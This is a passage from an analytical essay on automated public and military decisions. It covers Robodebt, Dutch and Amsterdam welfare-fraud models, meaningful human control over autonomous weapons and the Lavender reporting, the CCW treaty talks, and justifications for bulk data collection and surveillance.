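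She then had to disprove the debt. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by an Australian financial regulator, so she might have needed payslips from an employer that had closed years before. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented some of the people affected, describes clients hunting for old payslips and bank statements while the agency sent debt collectors or took money from their payments.

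*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate inquiry report, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero.

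Robodebt demanded repayment without formally alleging fraud, but people still experienced it as an accusation. Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry, wrote that it "made many people feel like criminals" and was "neither fair nor legal", as the legal magazine LSJ reported.

### Opacity, a bad rule or the burden of proof

Robbins's ban doesn't cover Robodebt, which used no machine learning and applied a rule that people wrote and anyone could read. This is a difficulty for his position because Robodebt harmed far more people than the Dutch model did.

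He has a good answer, because the ban is only one of his conditions for control. He also requires an explanation that justifies the decision. "You earned 26,000 dollars this year" explains why the student got a demand, but it doesn't justify the claim that she earned 1,000 dollars in a fortnight when she had no job. Robodebt therefore fails his more basic requirement. It does show that a decision isn't safe to automate just because people can read the rule. The Australian officials wrote a consideration into the program that could not support the conclusion, and reading the program would not have stopped them from using it.

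It still helped that the Australian rule was understandable, because the student or a tribunal could show the error by hand. The people whom MiDAS accused could say only that they were innocent. But the Australian government kept using the rule for years after tribunals had seen the flaw, so an understandable rule helps only if somebody has the power to stop its use.

Correcting either the averaging rule or the burden of proof would have spared the student the false demand for 4,550 dollars. If the Australian government had used her employer's actual fortnightly records instead of the annual figure, it would not have sent the demand. If it had kept the averaging but had to prove each debt before asking for money, an official would have contacted the employer, seen the dates and closed the file. She would still have received the demand if the government had only printed the averaging formula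 at the top of every letter.

Moving the burden of proof to the agency would have helped some people that a better rule would have missed, such as those whose employers had reported the wrong dates. It would also have made the scheme far more expensive. That expense is part of the reason to do it, because an agency that has to check its own suspicions soon notices if most of them are false. An agency that waits for claimants to object may count everyone who gives up as a success.

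People who apply for a benefit normally have to show that they qualify, which is reasonable because an agency could not work if it had to prove that they did not. A parent who applies today has current payslips and knows which documents the form requires. This is quite different from an agency demanding evidence from six years ago, or demanding it without saying what is missing, and then treating silence as a debt or fraud.

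In the Netherlands, a different burden of proof would have saved parents whose documents the office had lost. The parent who really was 200 euros short needed a better rule, because the office would still have claimed back all 12,000 euros, whoever had to prove the case. When a parent asked which document was missing, any official with her file could have told her, but the office withheld the answer.

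Opaque models can still do harm, but the Dutch and Australian cases suggest that banning machine learning would have prevented only a small part of the damage. The requirement to state an act, evidence and grounds for inferring intent before accusing anyone would have prevented much more, and it applies to a threshold of 3,000 euros as well as to a neural network.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

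Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults from the start. In 2021, the city began developing Smart Check, a model meant to pick out applications for social assistance that deserved a closer look, not to accuse the applicants. According to the Algoritmeregister, the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, the model used 15 data points, was trained on past applications, and passed its selections to an employee for checking.

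Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found that a model in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients for investigation using 315 inputs, including their gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective impressions of them. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) recounts an earlier case about another Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, in which the government did not even show the court its risk model. Amsterdam, by contrast, gave journalists several versions of its model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

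Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. This kind of model calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, like the formula for loan defaults, except that each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. An official can therefore see how much each fact added to an applicant's score.

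The designers left out sensitive characteristics such as nationality, but in testing the model was still biased against migrants and men. The city then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others, and tried the revised model on live applications. This time the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of the 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city found the system neither fair nor effective enough and scrapped it.

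Readable contributions did little to prevent this. Every contribution to one applicant's score could look plausible, so the city had to count errors for each group to find the bias, as with the mole software's errors on dark skin. Removing the bias from old cases also didn't guarantee fairness to new applicants, who may differ from the people in the records. A deeper problem is that the model learned from records of which applications had "required further investigation", and that label depended partly on earlier officials' judgement.

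Amsterdam's pilot is thus a warning about explainable models, but also a rare example of a city that tested a system and then gave it up. For applicants, abandoning the model makes selection fairer only if the caseworkers who now select their files do better on the same measure.

### The case for scoring claims

There is good evidence that officials can be worse than models. The Dutch benefits office put nationality into its model partly because of the "Bulgarian fraud" of 2013, in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register for benefits. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed the press for hyping the fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Officials also searched for applicants of particular nationalities in their own fraud investigations, which the privacy regulator ruled discriminatory. The model gave nationality less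 and less weight as it received more examples of correct claims from foreigners. By October 2018 nationality no longer helped to predict errors in childcare claims, and the office removed it from the model.

Training the model therefore corrected a prejudice that people had put into it, but this took five years. A later analysis found that another indicator, based on the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The highest scores still went disproportionately to low-income single parents without Dutch nationality.

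Random checks would avoid prejudice altogether, but they waste the time of many more innocent people. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims contain serious errors and an agency can check 1,000. Random checks would find about 50 errors and bother 950 people whose claims are correct. If a model selected the claims instead, and 30 per cent of those it selected had serious errors, the agency would find 300 errors and bother 700 people. Finding 300 errors at random would take about 6,000 checks, 5,700 of them on innocent people.

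That is the strongest argument for scoring, but one group can be heavily over-represented among those 700 people. Suppose that 1,900 of the 9,500 people with correct claims are single mothers, and that they make up half of the 700. A single mother with a correct claim then has an 18 per cent chance of being checked, against less than 5 per cent for everyone else with a correct claim. Random selection would give both groups a 10 per cent chance, so the model nearly doubles the burden on single mothers even though it reduces the total.

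Whether she can fairly object depends largely on what a check involves. The saving may well justify the difference if an official phones her, asks about one invoice and keeps paying her in the meantime. The saving probably doesn't justify it if the check delays her first payment for months, as sometimes happened in the Netherlands.

Supporters also need a reliable measure of how often the model is right. Dutch officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the claims that the model selected, and claimants objected to only about 4 per cent of the selections. These figures are not reliable evidence that the model was accurate, because a cut could mean only that a document was missing, and people who don't know what they did wrong have little to put in an objection. The office then used these decisions as new training examples, from which the model could learn to predict who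 was likely to lose a benefit rather than who had made a false claim.

Claimants may refuse to accept more checks on some of them in return for fewer checks overall, even if the figures are good. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Offering a right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly. A city council that wants to know whether claimants would accept this trade will have to ask them.

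## Decisions to shoot

Soldiers must have good enough reasons before they fire, because a man they wrongly kill cannot appeal and recover what he lost, as a claimant wrongly accused of fraud may be able to. Afterwards, his family, a court or the army may still ask why he died. In war, international law sets out much of what a good answer must contain.

### What a lawful attack requires

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* starts from three principles in the laws of war. Distinction allows soldiers to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects such as tanks. They may not attack an enemy who has surrendered. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires soldiers to do what is feasible to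 verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher in a courtyard, and a family of five lives next door. "There is a rocket launcher in the courtyard" is a descriptive statement that somebody could check by going there. The number of people next door is also a matter of fact, though it may be hard to establish from the air. But "five deaths would be excessive" is an evaluative judgement. The law doesn't specify how many deaths destroying a launcher can justify, and two conscientious commanders could disagree even if both had the facts right. Whether a precaution is "feasible" is also an evaluative judgement, since the commander could nearly always have watched the courtyard for another hour.

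Distinction is easiest to apply to tanks and uniformed soldiers. Where fighters wear no uniform, a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats. The law requires that he be presumed a civilian in cases of doubt, but someone has to judge how much doubt is enough to rule out shooting.

Robbins's rule would let software report the launcher and count the people nearby, but would require a person to decide whether the attack was proportionate. A commander can sometimes avoid that decision with a cautious rule, such as never attacking when anyone else is within 200 metres. Such a rule confines the weapon to cases in which there are probably no civilian lives to weigh against destroying the launcher.

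### Weapons that fire and software that proposes

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition covers many existing weapons. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to attack, and Israel's Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets. Amoroso and Tamburrini think even landmines arguably qualify. Since the definition includes weapons that hardly anyone objects to, such as machines that shoot at shells, they use it only as a starting point.

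Other software proposes targets and leaves the firing to people. Elke Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* describes ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let ground vehicle crews find and engage targets three times faster. It gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, and the army stresses that the machine cannot fire. Schwarz replies that the moral difficulty lies in selecting targets as well as in firing. A crew that fires at whatever appears on the list has delegated the choice of target.

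The difference still matters, because someone who receives a proposal has a chance to check it. It also matters for lawmakers, because a treaty that covers only weapons that engage targets without human intervention could leave target lists unregulated, no matter how little attention people pay to them.

### Three roles for people

Amoroso and Tamburrini use the law and the idea of human dignity to derive three roles for people, and they think human control is meaningful only if it preserves all three.

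People must act as a fail-safe, because machines make mistakes that people would not. In tests designed to fool them, image recognition systems have classified school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. A weapon could be more accurate than soldiers on average and still make disastrous errors that any soldier would have caught.

For example, suppose a weapon encounters 900 civilian vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of them for tanks, while a soldier looking at the same images would mistake 5 per cent.

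Weapon alone: 0.02 × 900 = 18 wrong targets

Soldier alone: 0.05 × 900 = 45 wrong targets

Both must agree, with unrelated mistakes: 0.02 × 0.05 × 900 ≈ 1 wrong target

The soldier judges the images less accurately than the weapon does, but she still prevents 17 of its 18 mistakes. Together, they also miss more real tanks than the weapon would alone. The benefit depends on the soldier judging the images independently. If she accepts whatever the weapon reports, all 18 mistakes remain.

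People must also be accountable, so that an error nobody could have foreseen does not leave a responsibility gap. Some lawyers propose that the state pay for all damage, regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation cannot replace punishment, because punishment is also a way of declaring that the act was wrong.

The philosopher Susanne Burri sees less of a problem. She argues that a conscientious commander deploys such a weapon only where she can establish beforehand that its attacks will be permissible. If she deploys it anywhere else, she is responsible for the results. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she can establish this only if the battlefield is still as she expected when the weapon fires. In a crowded city, conditions may soon change.

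Finally, people must exercise moral agency, so that a decision to kill is traceable to someone's intentions. Robert Sparrow, whose argument about responsibility started much of this debate, writes that when an autonomous weapon attacks, there is "no one who decides" whether the target should live or die. He finds this deeply disrespectful. Burri compares the weapon to a lion, which shows no disrespect to its prey. The comparison fails because a commander launches the weapon, while nobody sends the lion. But this is also a difficulty for Sparrow, since the commander did make a decision, perhaps a careful one.

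Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of human control over weapons by default and allow exceptions only where states agree on them for particular weapons and uses, such as missile defense. This is prudent, but it gives every state that already owns such a weapon a reason to reject the default.

### Judgement under pressure

Schwarz doubts that keeping a person in the process will preserve moral judgement. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, she draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control. To exercise moral agency, an operator must see herself as responsible, know enough about what she is doing, and decide by a process that is her own. Schwarz argues that AI targeting systems undermine these conditions because human thinking is limited, the software is opaque and the work is fast.

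Her account of the cognitive limits comes from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. People reason slowly and deliberately about unfamiliar or weighty matters, and quickly and automatically about routine ones. When they reason automatically, they play down doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. An operator who sees one target after another on a screen will tend to treat the decisions as routine, although each is about whether to kill someone. Automation bias makes the operator even less likely to look for evidence that the machine is wrong.

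Schwarz also rejects the idea that weapons are neutral tools. A system that an army buys to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing encourages operators to see a pause as a fault, even though they may need that pause to make a moral decision.

She adds, following the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, that people can show mercy. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep beside his rifle may lawfully shoot him but may also decide not to. A machine that applied the law perfectly would have no reason to spare him, and testing its legal accuracy would not reveal the loss of mercy.

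The evidence on human reviewers supports much of Schwarz's argument, but not the conclusion that people can never stay in control of such systems. The hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores because they had their own information. An intelligence officer with a day to study one building is in a similar position. Schwarz's argument applies best when reviewers have long lists and short deadlines, and armies hope to use the software to get through long lists quickly.

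### Reasons owed to the dead

The man who was shot will never hear the reasons, so it is not obvious what anyone could owe him. One answer is that somebody must have had reasons they could have told him to his face. This fits Sparrow's view that soldiers must acknowledge even an enemy as a person.

Ordinary warfare is hard to reconcile with this demand. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it. If a dead man's brother asked why they killed him, the crew could answer only that he was an enemy soldier. The law accepts that reason, and the reason would be no better if a person had aimed at him individually.

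The demand for an explanation is much stronger when the attacker has inferred from someone's phone calls, contacts and movements that he is a fighter. "He was a soldier" is then the claim in dispute, so his brother needs to know what the inference was based on.

### Wood's case for limits set beforehand

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) defends the use of some weapons that nobody can supervise or recall after launch. He argues that people can control such a weapon through the limits they set on it beforehand.

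His main analogy is the thermostat in his office. He sets it to 72°F (about 22°C), and it runs the heating and cooling without further input from him. He controls the temperature even though he isn't watching it.

In Wood's harder version of the example, a colleague who may fall ill in a cold room because of a medical condition is coming to a meeting. The thermostat now uses machine learning to keep the room feeling like 72 degrees to Wood. He is wearing a thick sweater, so it cools the room. The thermostat has not responded to his moral reason for keeping the room warm, so it seems to fail the tracking condition. Wood thinks the thermostat is still under his control and that he is at fault for forgetting about his colleague.

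Defenders of the tracking condition could reply that they apply it to the whole system, which includes Wood as well as the smart thermostat. Because Wood is forgetful, that system does fail to respond to the colleague's needs. The two sides agree about what went wrong, but Wood uses "control" to mean the power to direct a machine, while his opponents also require that the power be used well. He says that even someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally.

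A commander can limit a weapon's explosive power and range, where and when it operates, and what it may attack. A drone with a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to distinguish tanks from cars, but can't distinguish them from bulldozers. The commander could keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed. She could also add a camera and require all the sensors to agree before it fires. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop but don't need to be in the firing loop.

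He also argues that a stricter requirement would amount to a ban. If people had to control every attack, as Article 36 demanded, armies would have to give up missile defences that react faster than any operator can. The requirement might even rule out shells that scatter many warheads, because nobody can foresee exactly where each will land.

### Extending and offloading the will

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if people decide what outcome they want, understand the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and use it to carry out their decision. A system is "will-offloading" if people defer to it instead of deciding for themselves. His main example of a will-offloading system is software that recommends targets. The analyst sees the software's recommendation before she has thought about the case, and it shapes everything she considers afterwards.

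An unsupervised weapon may be under better control than a target list that a person approves line by line, because the commander had to think through the engagement before launching the weapon. This reverses the usual ranking and is consistent with Robbins's view that a person's approval doesn't show that a person decided.

One could object that an officer who sets the criteria for a target list does the same thing as a commander who sets the limits on a weapon. Wood replies that the commander has to consider a particular engagement and its likely bystanders, while the analysts receive ready-made decisions. But an officer could set the criteria for a list with great care, and a commander could copy last week's settings into a weapon without thinking. Wood also allows that good design and training can make recommendation software an aid to judgement. The distinction therefore depends more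 on how a system is used than on what kind of system it is.

Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and that users are competent, and he excludes weapons that go on learning after launch. The limits must be tight because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, the enemy could move a radar from an empty hillside to the grounds of a hospital during the Harpy's nine hours in the air. They make the same objection to the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is enough. They think it is enough for targets known in advance, but not for those that turn up later. Wood can answer that the commander should allow the weapon twenty minutes instead of nine hours. That is a good answer, but it gives up the long search that makes the Harpy useful.

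### The promise of fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. Machines feel no fear, anger or frustration, and their designers could program them to hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin acknowledged that "daunting problems" remained, above all in recognising targets.

If he is right, keeping people in charge could lead to more civilian deaths. If a panicking soldier shot a child, it would be hard to tell the parents that the army had a more accurate weapon but wanted a person to decide. Sparrow's argument from respect does not justify that choice to them, because their child was also owed respect.

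However, a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the worry that autonomous weapons make wars easier to wage. If an army carries out 100 attacks and 10 per cent hit the wrong target, it makes 10 mistakes. If a new weapon lowers the error rate to 4 per cent, but is so cheap and safe to use that the army carries out 500 attacks, the army makes 20 mistakes.

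The army also has to measure the error rate honestly, which was impossible while the US government counted men of military age killed by drones as combatants by default. An army could also keep the soldier and add a machine that can stop him from firing at a bus but cannot fire by itself. This would prevent some mistakes without taking over the decision to kill. Arkin's argument is strongest where outcomes are easy to check, as with tanks, and in those cases the commander can usually state her reasons too.

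### Whether earlier reasons are enough

Suppose a commander orders Wood's anti-tank weapon to destroy armoured vehicles in one square of the map between two and four in the morning. It destroys a tank and kills the driver. If someone asks why he died, she can say that he was driving an enemy tank through a place where she had good grounds to expect no civilian vehicles. She had that reason before she knew he existed, but it applies to him and justifies the attack. Nobody needs to know how the weapon weighted sound against vibration to understand why he was killed.

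Suppose that the driver was a civilian on a bulldozer. Her reason for attacking tanks doesn't apply to him, but she can still explain that she took the risk because scouts had seen no building work there and the tanks were about to attack a village. A court can examine whether that was reasonable. Her explanation covers the decision to launch, which is the decision that a person made. An artillery crew could explain about as much after a stray shell.

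Limits set beforehand help much less if the order is to attack "militants" and the weapon recognises them by patterns learned from data. The commander can explain why she wanted to kill militants and why she chose the district and the hour, but not why the weapon classified a man it killed as a militant. Her reasons justify his death only if he was a militant, which his family disputes.

Wood's argument therefore succeeds for targets that people can describe in checkable terms, but Robbins's objection stands when the machine has to judge what counts as a target. Proportionality is a separate problem. The commander can restrict the weapon to places where civilians are unlikely to be, but if a bus stops beside a targeted tank, nobody is there to judge whether destroying the tank still justifies the expected harm to civilians.

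### The reporting on Lavender

The best-known test of human approval comes from the war in Gaza. In *Lavender* (2024), an article for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported what six Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system of that name. They said that it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

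According to the officers, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's identifications, found that about 90 per cent were correct, and then approved its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. Officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. The people misidentified reportedly included police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

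The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

Abraham's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or the records of the strikes. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described its procedures and the officers described what they did. Officers can use software as a target list even when the procedures define it as a database, much as the benefits officer's flags stopped being only suggestions once she began approving one every four minutes.

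If the officers' figures are right, the approval was nominal. At 20 seconds each, one person working eight hours a day could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 days. At two hours each, the work would take 40 officers about a year. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake, and checking that a target was male would spare only the women among them. An officer would have approved each strike, but the only reason he could give a dead man's family would be that the system had marked him.

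The 90 per cent figure is also less reliable than it looks. One source told Abraham that the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers. The figure also depended partly on whom the people checking the sample counted as operatives. Even a reliable figure would describe only the list as a whole and would not show which tenth of the people on it were civilians.

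The officers also said that, in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. The army denied deciding this by category. Such a ceiling would not be opaque, since anyone could read and apply it. But it would settle the evaluative question of how many civilian deaths are acceptable once for thousands of different strikes, as the Dutch threshold of 3,000 euros settled the question of intent.

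### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The phrase "meaningful human control" has largely dropped out of the negotiating texts. Wood explains that the group of government experts now writes of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", probably because some states had come to see the older phrase as too political. He sees the new wording as the latest version of the same idea. The new wording makes explicit that the right amount of control varies with the situation. This is sensible for missile shields, but it also makes it easier for a state to argue that very little control was appropriate.

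The experts' 2025 draft required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and "explainable to those responsible for their use". This is close to Robbins's view that the person using a system needs the explanation. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that US and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed on the last day of talks in September 2026. They also removed a reference to ethical considerations and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack.

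The last of these would have applied most directly to a system like Lavender. It might not have changed much, since an army could count a 20-second check as a review. But without it, the text requires even less of an army that uses target lists.

Most governments want more international rules on AI weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported this or were open to it, according to the legal news service JURIST.

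The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three, after Russian objections, both expressions had gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) gives a similar account of the result. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

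The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Reuters's *Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia's argument is partly right, because an army that sends a weapon into a market where it cannot tell shoppers from soldiers breaks the principle of distinction, whoever or whatever selects the targets. But the existing principles do not specify how long a reviewer must look at a target, what she must know, or whether a reviewer is required. The officers' account of Lavender differs from the army's on these points.

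### Promises of human control

The United States and China have made broader statements outside the treaty talks. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In its own account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

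Such promises could still matter for nuclear weapons, where there are few decisions and presidents make them. They mean much less for target lists, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is involved in the decision. An army could therefore keep the promise without changing anything.

In the United States, companies and the government also disagree over whether a company may limit how the military uses its AI. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one in September and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

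The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

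The case bears on Robbins's point that designers can exercise control before any operator sees an output, although the courts were not deciding whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. A supplier that refuses to let its model select targets prevents that use more reliably than an officer who has 20 seconds to check each name. The government can fairly answer that voters did not elect Anthropic, and that an army cannot depend on software that its maker might alter during a war. If companies should not set the limits for those reasons, the government has to set them itself, but in Geneva it opposed making them binding.

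## Decisions to collect and keep personal data

The Israeli officers said Lavender picked men out by their phone calls, which software can do only if an agency already holds records of those calls. Most people in such records have done nothing wrong and will never hear from the agency. If one of them asks the agency why it keeps her data, it may reply that nobody has ever looked at the data.

### Records that nobody reads

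Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines give the authorities the booking record of every passenger who flies into or out of the EU. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system in *Ligue des droits humains*. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) held that this transfer interferes with privacy whatever officials later do with the records. One booking may reveal little, but several together can show where someone travels and with whom, how much money she has, what she eats and perhaps whether she is ill.

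Robbins also thinks the state needs a justification as soon as it takes the data, because he believes people own the information about themselves. That is debatable, since a phone company has some claim to its own call records. But two other harms don't depend on who owns the data.

Personal data collected for a good reason can later be misused. In an example from Robbins, British agencies have good reason to collect all communications into and out of Ireland while the Irish Republican Army is a threat. When the threat fades, they may continue the collection and keep the old records in case they prove useful. Robbins proposes linking all collected data to the filter that selected it, and deleting the data once the filter is no longer justified.

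The other harm is that people change their behaviour. Robbins cites a Pew Research Center poll in which a quarter of Americans said they had changed what they do online because of government surveillance. The figure doesn't distinguish switching email provider from leaving a political group, which would be much worse. People can make either change even if the state never collected their data, because they react to what they believe it is doing. Telling them that nobody reads the records helps only if they believe it.

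### Collecting, keeping and singling out

Suppose a woman flies from Brussels to Istanbul to visit her sister. When the state orders airlines to hand over all their booking records, it decides to collect data on every passenger. It can defend that decision without mentioning her, by arguing that terrorists use such flights and could easily evade an incomplete list.

Three years later, the state still has her record. The general argument is now weaker, because officials have checked her and found nothing. If they want to keep her record but not everyone's, they need a reason specific to her.

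The authorities certainly need an explanation if they take a woman aside at the airport or start reading her messages. "We check everyone" explains how they got her name, but not why they chose her.

These decisions are easy to confuse because "collect" is a vague word. Robbins follows an email through four stages. The agency's equipment copies it from a cable, filters discard it if it matches nothing of interest, the agency stores it if it does match, and an analyst's search may eventually bring it up. He compares the first stage to putting a suitcase on the belt of an airport scanner. The airport has the suitcase, but we wouldn't say the airport had collected it until the machine diverted it for inspection.

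The comparison works only if staff can't open the suitcases on the belt. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) could use a program called XKeyscore to search unfiltered data for up to five days. Robbins says that, if this is right, the agency had already collected all of that data, which it could justify only if everyone who used the internet posed a threat.

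### Reasonable suspicion as a condition

In the interview with Delta, Robbins accepted that agencies must keep some details of their systems secret. He proposed a rule that the public could impose without knowing those details. Under this rule, a human analyst must be able to articulate reasonable suspicion against a person before an agency starts collecting all of that person's information.

An analyst might satisfy this rule with the reason "he sent money to a man who was buying detonators", but not with "the system flagged him". The suspicion could still be mistaken, but a judge can examine the analyst's stated grounds.

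Robbins and Henschke (2017), in *Designing for democracy*, had already proposed a related limit. They did not expect explainable AI to succeed soon with deep learning, so they instead asked which tasks suit an algorithm that can't explain itself. They concluded that governments should either use such algorithms only where the lack of an explanation is acceptable or add human oversight. In their view, an algorithm should not put someone on a no-fly list by itself, because only a human can take moral responsibility for restricting a person's rights.

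The reasonable suspicion rule is stricter than human oversight because it requires the analyst to supply the grounds for suspicion. Under human oversight, an official could simply confirm every name on the list.

That rule cannot govern the decision to collect in bulk, since the agency knows that most of the people affected are innocent. Robbins therefore asks the agency to justify the filter. The filter "all messages into and out of Syria" covers many innocent people, but anyone can understand it and argue about whether the threat is serious enough. A person could also check by hand whether a message matched. None of this is possible with a deep learning filter trained on the messages of past terrorists.

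Robbins also doubts that such a filter would work for long. Terrorists change how they communicate, partly because they know that agencies are watching, whereas cancerous moles don't change their appearance to fool a classifier. He concedes that a learned filter would be acceptable if it proved robust and effective, but he thinks this is highly improbable.

This concession makes his objection to learned filters depend on evidence about how well they work, even though nobody could explain why they select a particular message. That is consistent with the rest of his view if the filter decides only which messages the agency stores and an analyst still needs grounds before investigating anyone, but not if a match is enough to single someone out.

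### Finding people nobody suspects

Agencies can object that requiring prior suspicion would defeat the purpose of bulk data, which they want in order to find people they don't already suspect. The Court of Justice accepted this argument for air passengers, reasoning that exempting some groups would make the checks easy to evade.

The objection is sound if the demand applies to collecting everyone's data, but not if it applies to singling someone out. Suppose police find a bomb-maker's phone, and a search of stored records shows that an unknown number called it five times the night before an attack. An analyst can now state grounds for singling out the caller. The agency collected the record before it suspected the caller, but it can still wait for those grounds before reading the caller's messages.

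It is harder to say what agencies owe to people who are only loosely connected to a suspect. In *Bulk Collection, Intrusion and Domination*, the philosopher Tom Sorell describes how the NSA searched phone records. It started with a target under reasonable suspicion, then looked at the numbers in contact with that target, and then at the contacts of those numbers. Each step is called a hop, and the limit was three hops at first and later two. If every number had been in contact with 40 others and none of the contacts overlapped, a search from one target would reach more than 60,000 numbers in three hops and about 1,600 in two.

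One hop: 40 numbers

Two hops: 40 × 40 = 1,600 more

Three hops: 40 × 1,600 = 64,000 more

The agency needed grounds for suspicion only for the first person. People's contacts overlap, which lowers the totals, but a single pizza restaurant with thousands of customers can raise them. Sorell expects analysts to ignore the restaurant. They may be less sure whether to ignore a cousin who calls often, so they should need grounds beyond the link in the records before they investigate the cousin.

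### Sorting by machine and reading by people

Defenders of bulk collection also argue that a machine that filters records intrudes less than a person who reads them. Sorell supports this view by arguing that we lose privacy when somebody pays attention to our information, not when we lose control of it. If an earthquake buries a man's letters, he no longer controls them, but they remain private as long as nobody digs them up. Similarly, a teacher who has collected exam scripts has not yet read them. An algorithm has no curiosity, and it can link phone numbers without revealing whose they are or what anyone said.

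Sorell is right that this is much less intrusive than a hidden camera in a bedroom. But the buried letters are safe because they would be difficult to dig up, whereas agencies design their databases so that analysts can find a record quickly. He acknowledges that call records alone might suggest an affair or a gambling habit. The machine isn't curious, but that doesn't protect anyone it selects, because its results also determine whom people look at next.

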